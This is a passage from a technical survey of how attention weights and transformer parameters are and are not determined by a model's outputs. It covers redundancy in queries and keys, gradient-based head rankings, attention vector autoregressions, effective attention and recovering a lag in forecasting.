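Morrow counts how many parameters this freedom makes redundant. A head whose queries and keys have $D$ entries, in a model with vectors of length $E$, has $2DE$ parameters in its query and key matrices. The matrix $S$ has $D^2$ free entries, so the head's function leaves $D^2$ of those parameters undetermined, a share of $D/(2E)$. The redundancy consists of directions in which all the entries can change together, not of $D^2$ particular entries.

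In a single head with $D = E$, half of the query and key parameters are undetermined. With $H$ heads of $D = E/H$ entries each, the share falls to $1/(2H)$. In the original transformer, where $E = 512$ and $D = 64$, each head has 65,536 query and key parameters, of which 4,096 are undetermined, or one in sixteen. The same share of the value and output parameters is undetermined, so the share for the whole layer is also one in sixteen.

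Later changes to the transformer reduce the surplus further. Rotary position encoding rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle that depends on the position. This puts a rotation between the query and key matrices in the score, and that rotation depends on the distance between the two tokens. A matrix $S$ that leaves the score unchanged at every distance must commute with all of these rotations. Morrow sketches an argument, but not a full proof, that only a scaling and a rotation within each pair of entries do so. This leaves two free numbers per pair, or $D$ per head instead of $D^2$.

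In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix, so they must share one $S$. With $G$ groups, the surplus falls from $HD^2$ to $GD^2$. In the language model Llama-2-70B, which has 64 heads in 8 groups and $D = 128$, grouping cuts the surplus per layer from 1,048,576 to 131,072. Morrow gives 131,072 as an example of grouping and rotary positions combined, but that number accounts only for grouping. The paper's formula for the combination, $GD$, gives 1,024.

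Morrow suggests that this better use of parameters may be one reason why models with several heads perform well. The paper's training runs don't test this suggestion, because they compare optimizers on one small language model. They do illustrate that the surplus matters little to predictions. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, moved the parameters along undetermined directions. When Morrow replaced the query and key matrices every 200 steps with a balanced pair that had the same product, the loss didn't get worse.

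### Importance scores that depend on the description

The harmless rewritings can still mislead anyone who measures importance from the parameters. Some methods rank heads by the gradient of the loss, meaning the rate at which the prediction error changes as each parameter changes. A head with a large gradient then counts as important. Write $M = W^Q (W^K)^{\top}$ and let $\Gamma$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $M$. By the chain rule, the gradients for the two matrices are

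$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W^Q} = \Gamma\, W^K, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W^K} = \Gamma^{\top} W^Q.$$

Multiplying $W^Q$ by a number $c$ and dividing $W^K$ by $c$ leaves $M$ and $\Gamma$ unchanged, but it divides the query gradient by $c$ and multiplies the key gradient by $c$. If the original gradients have lengths $a$ and $b$, their combined length becomes

$$\sqrt{a^2/c^2 + b^2 c^2}.$$

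This score has a minimum, $\sqrt{2ab}$, but no maximum. Suppose one head has gradients of lengths 3 and 4, for a score of 5, and another has lengths 1 and 1, for a score of 1.4. Setting $c = 10$ in the second head changes its lengths to 0.1 and 10 and raises its score to 10, although both heads behave as before. Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that such rescalings can produce any ranking of the heads, provided none of the gradients is zero. The proof requires only that each head can be rescaled independently, since one can then raise each head's score as far as necessary without affecting the others.

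Kim tested this on trained models by rescaling the heads, checking that the predictions stayed the same, and ranking the heads again. In the median of 66 tests on single layers of text classifiers, only one of the three highest-ranked heads stayed in the top three. In 14 further tests, Kim ranked all the heads in a model and removed either the lowest or the highest 15%. The largest difference came from an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The original and rescaled parameters each gave a list of 22 heads to remove, and the lists differed in four heads. Removing the heads on the original list reduced accuracy to 50.92%, close to guessing, while removing those on the rescaled list left it at 94.84%.

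Kim chose these scales deliberately. In eight publicly available models, the scales that would balance the paired matrices lie between 0.837 and 1.077, so ordinary models are much closer to balance than some of the test cases. Milder rescaling also changes less. Across 324 tests on one classifier, the average overlap of the top three heads was 0.787 with mild scales and 0.512 with aggressive ones. But a mild rescaling of values and outputs still led to an accuracy gap of 17.89 percentage points on another task. Some compression software routinely rescales paired matrices, so the choice of scale matters in practice.

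Some scores avoid the problem. Multiplying the length of each parameter block by the length of its gradient cancels $c$, and so does balancing the two matrices before computing gradients. Removing a head and measuring the change in the output doesn't depend on the parameters' scale. In all 66 tests, each of the three methods picked the same top heads before and after rescaling. Kim adds that pruning with a balanced score can still consistently remove heads that the model needs.

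These rewritings don't change gradients with respect to the input, because those gradients depend only on the function the model computes. They also don't change gradients with respect to the attention weights, because they change neither the attention weights nor how the output depends on them.

### Attention as an autoregression

The rewritings so far concern parameters that a language model's reader rarely looks at. In a forecasting model the question returns to the lag weights. Antolin-Diaz and Rubio-Ramírez (2026), in *Attention-Based Vector Autoregressions*, a set of conference slides, apply softmax attention to economic time series. Let $y_t$ be a column of $n$ series at time $t$. The model turns each of the last $L$ observations into a vector $x_{t-\ell} = p_\ell + W_x y_{t-\ell}$, where $p_\ell$ encodes the lag, and uses the latest observation as the query. With $F = W_q^{\top} W_k$,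 the score of lag $\ell$ is

$$s_{t,\ell} = b_\ell + \frac{x_{t-1}^{\top} F\, x_{t-\ell}}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

The number $b_\ell$ is a preference for lag $\ell$ that does not depend on the data. A softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{t,\ell}$. The forecast is a constant plus a matrix $W_\mu$ times the weighted sum of value vectors.

Their Proposition 1 lists rewritings that leave the forecasts unchanged. These include the changes to queries and keys, to values and outputs, and to all scores at once, and a change of coordinates for the vectors $x_{t-\ell}$ that the next matrices undo. Corollary 1 then selects one representative. It sets the value matrix and the first $d$ columns of $W_x$ to the identity, where $d$ is the length of $x_{t-\ell}$. It also replaces the parameters $W_q$ and $W_k$ with $F$, which has rank $d_k$, and fixes $b_1 = 0$. For example, the lag preferences (0, 2)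 and (5, 7) give the same weights, but only (0, 2) satisfies $b_1 = 0$.

These are normalizations like the condition that MIDAS weights sum to one. They exclude the rewritings in the list, but that doesn't prove that there are no others. For models with several heads, Antolin-Diaz and Rubio-Ramírez mention another rewriting, a common shift of all the lag vectors $p_\ell$, which is ruled out only if the heads' matrices $F$ jointly have sufficient rank.

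With the normalizations in place, the forecast has the form

$$\mathbb{E}[y_t \mid \text{past}] = b_t + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_{t,\ell}\, B\, y_{t-\ell}, \qquad B = W_\mu W_x,$$

where $b_t$ collects the terms that don't multiply an observation. This is a vector autoregression whose coefficients change over time, and each lag matrix is a weight times one common matrix $B$. An MTD model with a shared transition matrix has the same structure, except that its weights are constant. Because the attention weights sum to one, the lag matrices always add up to $B$.

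For a single series, $B$ is a number. In an example adapted from the slides, $B = 0.9$ and the two lags have scores of $y_{t-1}^2$ and $0.5 + y_{t-1} y_{t-2}$. If the latest value is 2 and the one before is 1, the scores are 4 and 2.5, and the lag coefficients are 0.74 and 0.16. If the values are swapped, the scores are 1 and 2.5, and the coefficients are 0.16 and 0.74. The split between the lags depends on the values, but the coefficients still sum to 0.9.

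If $F = 0$, the weights do not depend on the data, and the model becomes an autoregression with constant coefficients. With a single head, the forecasting function then determines the weights unless $B = 0$, because each weight is the ratio of its lag matrix to $B$. The weights in a MIDAS regression are likewise undetermined when the slope is zero.

### An autoregression that needs two heads

The common matrix is a severe restriction. Antolin-Diaz and Rubio-Ramírez consider the process

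$$y_t = 1.70\, y_{t-1} - 0.7225\, y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t.$$

The effect of a one-unit shock to this series is 1.70 after one step, peaks at about 2.66 after five, and then declines. With constant weights, a single head would need $\alpha_1 B = 1.70$ and $\alpha_2 B = -0.7225$. It cannot produce both coefficients, because both weights are positive and so both products must have the same sign as $B$.

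Weights that vary with the data wouldn't help either. If we leave out the constant terms, any weights give a forecast of $B$ when the last two values are both 1, so $B$ would have to be 0.9775. When the latest value is 1 and the one before is −1, the correct forecast is 2.4225. But a weighted average of 1 and −1 is at most 1, so the head can forecast at most 0.9775.

Two heads solve the problem. Each has its own weights and its own multiplier, and the model adds their results. Antolin-Diaz and Rubio-Ramírez give the first head weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a multiplier of 2.5075, and the second head weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and a multiplier of −1.53. The coefficients come out as

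$$0.8 \times 2.5075 + 0.2 \times (-1.53) = 1.70,$$
$$0.2 \times 2.5075 + 0.8 \times (-1.53) = -0.7225.$$

They use the example to show that positive weights can produce coefficients of opposite sign. The example also shows that the weights are arbitrary, because for any two heads whose weights differ, one can solve these two equations for the multipliers. The table gives two more solutions, with rounded multipliers.

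| Head 1: weights on lags 1 and 2 | Head 2: weights on lags 1 and 2 | Multipliers | Average weight on lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 2.5075, −1.53 | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 2.003, −1.025 | 0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.9 | 5.341, −4.363 | 0.25 |

The models in all three rows make identical forecasts from every past. In the last row, both heads attend mostly to the second lag, although the first lag's coefficient is more than twice the second's. The model has four free numbers, one weight and one multiplier per head, while the process has only two coefficients. Fixing $b_1 = 0$ in each head doesn't remove this freedom, because varying $b_2$ still produces all of these sets of weights.

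This ambiguity is worse than the one from rewriting queries and keys, because here the heat maps would differ between equivalent models. A running model still computes definite weights, but nobody could work out which ones from its forecasts, however long the record. The forecasts do determine the coefficients 1.70 and −0.7225, each of which is the sum over heads of the head's weight times its multiplier.

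The same construction works for several series. Antolin-Diaz and Rubio-Ramírez prove that attention with constant weights can reproduce any vector autoregression with $L$ lags if it has $L$ heads and the vectors $x_{t-\ell}$ have as many entries as $y_t$. One can choose any weights for the heads as long as no head's weights are a linear combination of the others', and this choice uniquely determines the matrices that multiply the weights.

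### When the function determines the weights

A result about general attention layers seems to contradict this. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) study which nearby parameter values give the same function in a layer with several heads. They assume that the query, key, value and output matrices of every head have full rank and that no two heads have the same product $W^Q (W^K)^{\top}$. Under these conditions, the only nearby changes that keep the function the same come from inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between queries and keys or between values and outputs. These changes preserve the query-key products, so they preserve every attention weight.

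The result relies on a theorem by Tran and colleagues (2025). Let $A_h$ be the query-key product of head $h$ and $B_h$ its value-output product. By the theorem, if the $A_h$ are all different and the heads' outputs add up to zero on every input of every length, then every $B_h$ is zero. Now suppose that two sets of heads give the same function, so their difference is zero on every input. If some $A_h$ occurred in the first set but not in the second, it would be different from all the others, and its $B_h$ would have to be zero, which full rank rules out. So each query-key product in one set must also occur in the other, with the same value-output product.

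Both assumptions are needed. A head with $B_h = 0$ contributes nothing, so its attention weights could be anything without changing the function. Two heads with the same query-key product would have the same attention weights, so the function would depend only on the sum of their value-output products.

The autoregression with two heads has constant weights, so both heads have a query-key product of zero. It therefore satisfies neither the rank condition nor the condition that the heads differ. It also differs from the models Nguyen and Montúfar study, which have no biases or position information. In their models, a head with a query-key product of zero gives equal weight to everything. The autoregression can have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 only because of the lag preferences $b_\ell$.

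Constant weights allow different parameters to give the same model because they make each head a linear function of the past. The sum of the heads is then also linear, and it doesn't determine how to divide it between them. When the weights depend on the input, each head is nonlinear in a way that depends on its query-key product, and the theorem guarantees that heads with different products cannot cancel each other out.

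The proposition also leaves out the causal mask, but it still holds with one. The last token attends to the whole context with or without a mask, and in a model without position information, any token can be put last. Two masked layers that give the same outputs on every input must therefore also do so without the mask. Leaving out position information matters more, because most language models encode it, and the proposition doesn't establish whether the weights stay unique when heads have both different query-key products and fixed preferences for certain distances.

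Its premise is also strong, because the two layers must give the same output on every sequence of vectors. The first layer of a language model receives only embeddings from a finite vocabulary, and later layers receive only what earlier layers can produce. Two models could therefore give the same output on all possible text even if some of their layers do not meet this condition.

A function can determine the weights in principle and still give little information about them, as with lag weights whose effect is almost zero. The closer $F$ is to zero, the more nearly linear the heads become, and the harder it is to tell how their combined effect is divided between them. Antolin-Diaz and Rubio-Ramírez found signs that models with $F$ near zero suit economic data. In forecasts from seven macroeconomic series between 2010 and 2026, models with time-varying volatility did better when a prior held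 the attention weights closer to constant. Even if the weights of such a model are unique, a few decades of quarterly data are probably not enough to estimate them precisely.

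## Different attention weights that give the same output

A layer's output on one input usually doesn't determine its attention weights, though its outputs on all possible inputs can. Brunner and colleagues call a head's weights on a given input identifiable if the head's output on that input determines them uniquely. They proved that the weights are not identifiable whenever the input has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries.

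### More weights than equations

Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, each a single number. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give the output 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2, and the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2. The second set of weights is the first plus $0.2z$, where $z = (1, -2, 1)$. The entries of $z$ sum to 0, so adding a multiple of $z$ doesn't change the sum of the weights. Multiplying each entry by its token's value and adding the results also gives 1 − 4 + 3 = 0, so the output doesn't change either.

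We can prove the general case by counting equations in the same way. Suppose a position attends to $n$ tokens. Let $V$ be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' value vectors, each with $d_v$ entries, and let $a$ be the row vector of attention weights, so that the head returns $aV$. The rank of $V$, the number of linearly independent rows, can't exceed its number of columns, $d_v$, however many tokens there are. Multiplying $V$ by the output matrix $W^O$ can't raise the rank, so the same limit applies to what the head adds to the layer's output.

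The null space of the head on this input consists of all vectors $z$ with $zV = 0$. Adding such a vector to the weights leaves the output unchanged, since $(a + z)V = aV$. By the rank-nullity theorem, the null space has dimension

$$n - \operatorname{rank}(V) \ge n - d_v.$$

Attention weights must also sum to one, so the entries of $z$ must sum to zero. This adds one equation, equivalent to appending a column of ones to $V$, and leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions for $z$.

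The weights must also stay non-negative. A softmax gives every visible token a weight above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps all the weights positive. The longest permitted step along $z$ ends where the first weight reaches zero:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{j:\, z_j < 0} \frac{a_j}{|z_j|}.$$

Adding 0.3$z$ to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), and subtracting 0.2$z$ from the same weights gives (0, 1, 0). An output of 2 is therefore compatible with any weight on the middle token from 0 to 1.

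Brunner and colleagues note an exception when one token has all the weight, because the other tokens' weights are already zero and can't fall. A geometric result in *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of a vision model, helps explain this exception. A head that can produce every weighting can return every point in the convex hull of its value vectors, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. In the example, the hull is the interval from 1 to 3. Only one set of weights returns the end point 1, but infinitely many return each point between 1 and 3.

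With 100,000 tokens and value vectors of 128 entries, the attention weights can change in at least 100,000 − 128 − 1 = 99,871 independent directions without changing the output. In a causal model, this number applies to the last token, which attends to the whole context. At the first 129 positions, the proof doesn't guarantee any such direction. In *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of the same point for long contexts. They add that a head would need value vectors with almost a million entries for every possible weighting of a million tokens to give a different output.

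### Removing the part that cancels

Brunner and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a part that lies in the null space and a part perpendicular to it. They call the perpendicular part effective attention:

$$a^{\perp} = a - \operatorname{Proj}_{\text{null}}(a), \qquad a^{\perp} V = aV.$$

*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) explains how to compute effective attention. A singular value decomposition factors $V$ into $U \Sigma W^{\top}$, and the columns of $U$ with a singular value of zero span the null space. The effective attention is $a$ minus its projections onto these columns.

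In the three-token example, the null space contains every vector perpendicular to (1, 2, 3). Effective attention must therefore be a multiple of (1, 2, 3), and the multiple that gives an output of 2 is (0.143, 0.286, 0.429). Both sets of weights have this same effective attention. Its entries sum to 0.857 rather than 1 because the definition uses the larger null space, which includes vectors whose entries don't sum to zero.

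Effective attention can also have negative entries. If the first value is −1 instead of 1, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) return 1.6, and effective attention is (−0.114, 0.229, 0.343). The first entry is negative because multiplying −1 by a negative weight adds to the positive output. Contrary to Sun and Marasović's warning that some entries might exceed 1, none can, because a projection never lengthens a vector and the raw weights have a length of at most 1.

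Effective attention is the weight vector with the smallest sum of squares among all those that give the same output. Anyone can calculate it from the output and the value vectors, without the raw weights. Brunner and colleagues describe it as the part of the weights that affects the output, but it is more accurately a convention for choosing one of many equivalent sets of weights, much as a normalization picks one of many equivalent sets of parameters.

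This convention can give misleading results. If three tokens have values 1, 2 and 3, the attention weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) give an output of 1.03. Any non-negative weights that sum to one and produce this output must give the first token at least 0.97. Yet effective attention is (0.074, 0.147, 0.221), which gives the third token three times as much weight as the first.

Effective attention also depends on an arbitrary choice in how the model is written. Subtracting 2 from every value doesn't change the model's predictions if a bias at the end of the layer compensates. But if the values are then −1, 0 and 1, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) return 0, so effective attention is zero for every token. Two copies of a model can therefore have the same predictions and raw attention weights but different effective attention.

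### Evidence from BERT

Brunner and colleagues tested their idea on the language model BERT, whose value vectors have 64 entries, using Wikipedia samples of up to 128 tokens. Raw and effective attention were identical for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens, as the theory predicts. Beyond that length, the correlation between them fell as the inputs grew longer.

Raw attention, averaged by head, peaked in the middle layers on the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. This peak disappeared in effective attention, as did a peak on full stops and commas between layers 10 and 12. Clark and colleagues had already suggested in 2019, from gradients, that attention to the separator generally has no effect. Brunner and colleagues also examined one passage closely and found that effective attention made a link between a verb and a pronoun 48 positions away more visible, but they caution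 against drawing conclusions from a single example.

Whether the peak disappears depends partly on the length of the input. A token with a tiny value vector has little influence on the output at any length, and such attention sinks are common. But effective attention can remove the raw weight on the separator only from longer inputs. If an input has 50 tokens with linearly independent value vectors, there is no null space, so effective attention leaves that weight unchanged.

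Sun and Marasović ran a larger test on BERT after training it on five language tasks. They used an image classifier to sort 1,000 attention matrices per task by visual pattern. On the task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, vertical stripes, which mostly indicate attention to separators, fell from 31.8% of raw matrices to 13.0% of effective ones. Blocks, which indicate attention within a sentence, rose from 3.4% to 25.5%. In the last layer, the separator no longer dominated on most tasks, and nouns, verbs and pronouns gained weight. The special token at the start of the input kept its weight, unlike in Brunner and colleagues' example.

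The change on the paraphrase task is surprisingly large, because raw and effective attention should be identical for inputs with fewer than 64 tokens, unless their value vectors are linearly dependent. Brunner and colleagues report that inputs from the development set of the same corpus have 26 to 92 tokens, with an average of 58. Sun and Marasović may have padded the inputs to their maximum of 128 tokens and included the padding in the null space, which would mean that part of the change came from the padding rather than the text.

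Both tests used a model from 2018 and inputs of at most 128 tokens. Effective attention may not be useful on much longer inputs. If a head gave all its weight to one token, effective attention would leave only a fraction of that weight there and spread the rest over other tokens. The fractions for all tokens add up to the rank of $V$. With 100,000 tokens and value vectors of 128 entries, the average fraction is at most 0.00128, so effective attention would almost erase a strong focus on a typical token.

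Work on newer models offers only indirect evidence. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) examines the value vectors in the last layer of a pretrained language model and finds that in most heads, fewer than half of the available dimensions account for 90% of the variance. Some changes to the attention weights can therefore have little effect on the output, even if the input is too short to have an exact null space.

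Joshi and colleagues tested models that attend to only a small part of their context. In one setting, the language model Qwen3.5-27B attended to about 3.8% of the tokens while generating text, which changed the output of its attention layers by about 8.8%. On 58 programming tasks where every version produced a gradable patch, it solved 44, compared with 45 under full attention. Over all graded tasks, it solved 51.8%, compared with 61.4% under full attention, a gap they attribute mostly to crashes in their software. Very different weights can therefore lead to similar results in a current model. The theorem doesn't explain this similarity, because the weights don't give exactly the same output.

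### Reading the weights directly

Anyone who can run the model can print the weights, so nobody needs to infer them from the output. This objection to the theorem is decisive if the claim is only that a head gave the middle token a weight of 0.6.

The head would also have returned 2 with a weight of 0.2 on the middle token and 0.4 on each of the others. Later layers receive only this output, so the prediction would have been the same. The theorem therefore undermines the stronger conclusion people usually want to draw from a heat map, that the head returned 2 because the middle token got most of the weight.

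The raw weights still contain information that the output lacks. Suppose the middle value rises from 2 to 5 while the weights stay fixed. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) now return 3.8, whereas (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) return 2.6. For the first set, multiplying the change in value by the raw weight gives the correct increase, 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Using the effective attention weight of 0.286 instead would give only 0.86. The raw weight is therefore the right number to use when only the value vector changes, though replacing a token in a real model usually changes the weights as well.

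### Weights that a head could have computed

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights. The scores for an input form a matrix that is the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so the rank of the score matrix can't exceed $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. They argue that an alternative set of weights counts only if a score matrix of rank at most $d_k$ can produce it.

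They tested this on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they constructed 1,000 alternative sets of attention weights that were non-negative, summed to one at every position and gave the same output as the original weights. Taking logarithms turns weights back into scores, up to a constant for each position. Every recovered score matrix had a rank above the limit of 64, so the head could not have produced any of the alternatives.

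But Bhardwaj and colleagues generated the alternatives at random, and a random matrix almost never has low rank, so their test doesn't rule out reachable alternatives. They prove that alternatives within the rank limit do exist for scores before the softmax. For the weights after the softmax, they conclude only that smaller keys make them "more identifiable".

The rank limit also applies to the matrix as a whole, and we can infer little from it about a single position. In the three-token example, let the keys be the single numbers 0, 1 and 0. A query of $\ln 3$ gives the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and a query of $-\ln 2$ gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Every query returns 2, because the two outer tokens always get equal weights. If the keys are 1, 2 and 3 instead, the weights are proportional to 1, $r$ and $r^2$ for some positive $r$. They return 2 only if $r = 1$, so (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is the only reachable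 set of weights that gives this output.

For longer vectors, we can calculate how the output responds to a small change in the query while the keys and values stay fixed. The rates of change form the matrix

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_j a_j\, (k_j - \bar k)^{\top} (v_j - \bar v),$$

where $\bar k$ and $\bar v$ are the averages of the keys and values, weighted by attention. Apart from the factor in front, this is the covariance between keys and values. If $d_k = d_v$ and the matrix is invertible, every small change to the query changes the output. A small change to the query then can't move the weights along any of the 99,871 free directions. With keys of 0, 1 and 0 and values of 1, 2 and 3, the covariance is zero, which is why the query had no effect.

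This objection is therefore stronger than the random test suggests, provided that only the query may vary. It is weaker if the outputs need only be approximately equal. If value vectors vary mainly in half of their dimensions, as the results in *ReasonCACHE* suggest, many changes to the query may affect the output only slightly. If the tokens may also vary, changing them to change the keys would usually change $V$ and its null space too, because a model computes a token's key and value from the same vector. If the tokens and the model's parameters stay fixed, the only reachable weights are the ones the model computed.

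### A projection that keeps the sum

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, object to effective attention because its entries may be negative and may not sum to one. To get what they call efficient attention, they remove only the part of the weights that lies in the smaller null space, where every vector's entries sum to zero. In the three-token example, this removes a multiple of (1, −2, 1), so both (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

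The entries of efficient attention always sum to one. They also stay the same if we add a constant to every value, so they don't depend on that arbitrary choice in how the model is written. But Naim and Asher also claim that the entries can't be negative, which is false. With values of 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) become (−0.092, 0.333, 0.758). These entries sum to one and give the same output, 2.85, but they are not a probability distribution because one of them is negative.

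The proof uses induction on the number of tokens. It sets one token aside and applies the claim to the others, but the claim doesn't cover them because their weights no longer sum to one. To guarantee a probability distribution, one could choose the non-negative weights with the smallest sum of squares, which here are (0, 0.15, 0.85). Brunner and colleagues had considered variants like these and found it unclear how to interpret them.

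Naim and Asher tested efficient attention on four text classification datasets, using networks with a single attention layer instead of transformers. Replacing the raw weights with efficient ones barely changed the predictions. Both sets of weights give the same output vector by construction, so this result is more a check on the calculation than evidence about how well the weights explain the predictions.

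In another experiment, they subtracted every weight from one, computed efficient attention again and found clearly different predictions. For a 100-token review, the changed weights add up to 99 unless rescaled, so this may be a far larger change than any valid set of weights could cause. If the value vectors stay the same, different efficient attention guarantees a different output from the head, but not a different prediction, because the difference may have no effect in later layers.

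### One head on one input

The theorem concerns the weights of one head at one position, on one input. If the position gives positive weight to $n$ tokens, and $n > d_v + 1$, then infinitely many other sets of positive weights also sum to one and give exactly the same head output. These sets vary in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions. The value vectors stay fixed, and the theorem doesn't require that any query could produce the alternative weights.

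Another input has different value vectors and therefore a different null space, so weights that can replace the real ones on one input without changing the output may change it on another. The theorem therefore doesn't settle what a network's whole function determines about its parameters. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) studies this question for stacked attention layers and gives conditions under which one can work out every choice of score matrices and combined value matrix that produces a given function.

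The number of free directions also doesn't determine how far the weights can move. When the three-token head returns 2, the middle weight can have any value from 0 to 1. When it returns 2.85, there is still one free direction, but the weight on the third token must be between 0.85 and 0.925, so we can tell from the output alone that the third token got most of the weight.

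## Accurate prediction from the wrong part of the past

Two sets of weights can be equivalent because they give exactly the same model or exactly the same head output. Two trained models can also weight the past differently, make slightly different predictions and still be about equally accurate. A good accuracy score therefore doesn't show that a model relies on the part of the past that matters, even if the data contain ample evidence about which part that is.

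### A delay that hardly affects the forecast

Qian and Qian (2026), in *From Recoverability to Functional Use*, study this problem with simulated series whose true structure they know. In the simplest kind, an input $u$ affects an output $y$ after a fixed delay of $d$ steps:

$$y_t = \alpha\, u_{t-d} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon_t$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. All the weight belongs on a single lag, and the task is to find out which. A delay is recoverable if the best possible procedure would rarely choose a wrong candidate after seeing the whole series. Qian and Qian set the limit at an error rate of 5%.

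Let $d_0$ be the true delay and $d_1$ a rival. A forecaster that knows $\alpha$ and uses $d_0$ has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$. If it uses $d_1$, the error rises by the forecast margin,

$$\Delta = \frac{\alpha^2}{n} \sum_t \left(u_{t-d_0} - u_{t-d_1}\right)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of observations. For a stationary input with variance $\sigma_u^2$, the margin averages $2\alpha^2\sigma_u^2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the inputs at the two delays. With $\sigma_u^2 = 1$, a margin of 0.01 can come from a strong effect and almost identical inputs ($\alpha = 1$, $\rho = 0.995$). It can also come from a weak effect and quite different inputs ($\alpha = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.5$).

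To see how easily one could recover the delay, treat each series of $n$ outputs as a point in $n$-dimensional space. Each candidate delay predicts one such point, and the two points are $\sqrt{n\Delta}$ apart. Noise moves the observed series away from the true point, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. If both delays are equally likely beforehand, the best rule picks the nearer point. It goes wrong when the noise carries the series more than halfway towards the other one, which happens with probability

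$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{n\Delta}}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

With a noise variance of 1 and a margin of 0.01, using the wrong delay raises the expected squared error from 1 to 1.01, however long the series is. With 100 observations, even the best method for choosing between the delays picks the wrong one with probability $\Phi(-0.5)$, about 31%. This probability falls to 5.7% with 1,000 observations and to $\Phi(-5)$, below one in a million, with 10,000.

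This error depends on $n\Delta$, so the delay can become easier to recover even as the margin shrinks towards zero, as long as the margin shrinks more slowly than $1/n$. If $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{n}$, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 observations lowers the margin from 0.01 to 0.001 but raises $n\Delta$ from 100 to 1,000. If $\Delta = 1/n$, the error stays at 31% however many observations there are. Qian and Qian caution that a vanishing margin describes a sequence of different problems, for example with ever weaker effects. In one fixed system, the margin need not shrink as data accumulate.

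The best rule uses only the forecast errors, because the nearer point is the one with the smaller total squared error. With 10,000 observations, the difference between the two delays' mean squared errors averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of only 0.002, because both sets of errors include the same noise and most of it cancels. A single forecaster's mean squared error has a standard deviation of 0.014. Comparing the two delays on the same series would therefore identify the true one, but a score of 1.01 from one model alone would give no reason to suspect a wrong delay.

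### Past outputs as a substitute for the true lag

A trained forecaster also chooses its coefficients, so it can partly compensate for a wrong delay. Qian and Qian examine this with a process in which the output also depends on its own previous value:

$$y_t = a\, y_{t-1} + b\, u_{t-d} + \varepsilon_t.$$

In one of their cases, $a = 0.3$, $b = 0.5$, the true delay is two steps and the noise variance is 0.04. The input has variance 1, and successive values have a correlation of 0.85. If a forecaster uses the input from one step back and keeps the original coefficients, its expected squared error rises by 0.075. Refitting the wrong input's coefficient reduces this increase to 0.069, and also refitting the past output's coefficient reduces it to 0.046.

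The past output helps because $y_{t-1}$ depends on $u_{t-3}$. The missing input, $u_{t-2}$, lies between $u_{t-3}$ and $u_{t-1}$, so the forecaster can estimate it from a neighbour on each side. The forecaster's best coefficients are about 0.59 for the past output and 0.28 for the input one step back. Anyone who read these as facts about the process would think the output is twice as persistent as it is and the input acts one step earlier than it does.

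Qian and Qian give a general formula for the margin after refitting:

$$\Delta_{\text{refit}} = b^2\, \operatorname{Var}(u_{t-d_0} \mid y_{t-1})\, (1 - r^2).$$

The variance term measures the part of the true input that the past output doesn't explain. The number $r$ is the correlation between the true and wrong inputs after removing from each what the past output explains. The margin is zero if the past output and the wrong input together determine the true input.

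In the example, the substitution more than doubles the expected squared error, from 0.04 to 0.086, but the forecaster still explains 83% of the variance of the output, compared with 92% for the correct model. With a noise variance of 1, the past output is a poorer record of earlier inputs and the increase in error is larger, at 0.065. However, this is only 6.5% of the correct model's error, so it is easy to overlook.

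### When the lowest error identifies the delay

Suppose a researcher trains a separate forecaster for each candidate delay and keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out data. Imperfect training and a small held-out set both distort the comparison. Qian and Qian measure this distortion by $\tau$, the largest gap, over all candidates, between the measured error and the expected error of an ideally fitted forecaster. If $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest margin between the true delay and any rival, the stability ratio is

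$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\min}}{2\tau}.$$

This procedure selects the true delay whenever $S$ is above 1. The distortion can raise the true delay's measured error by at most $\tau$ and lower another delay's by at most $\tau$, so the other delay's measured error is still higher by at least $\Delta_{\min} - 2\tau$. If the ideal errors are 1 and 1.01 and $\tau = 0.004$, the true delay's measured error is at most 1.004 and the other's is at least 1.006. With $\tau = 0.006$, the order could reverse, but it might not, because both errors might shift in the same direction.

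Qian and Qian first simulated 450,000 samples with known ideal errors, 5,000 for each of 90 combinations of margin, sample size and noise. The procedure never chose the wrong delay in the 97,238 samples with a ratio above 1, and it chose wrongly in 19.48% of the others. The theorem guarantees the first result, so it mainly checks that the simulation works. The second is more informative, because the procedure was still right about four times in five without the guarantee.

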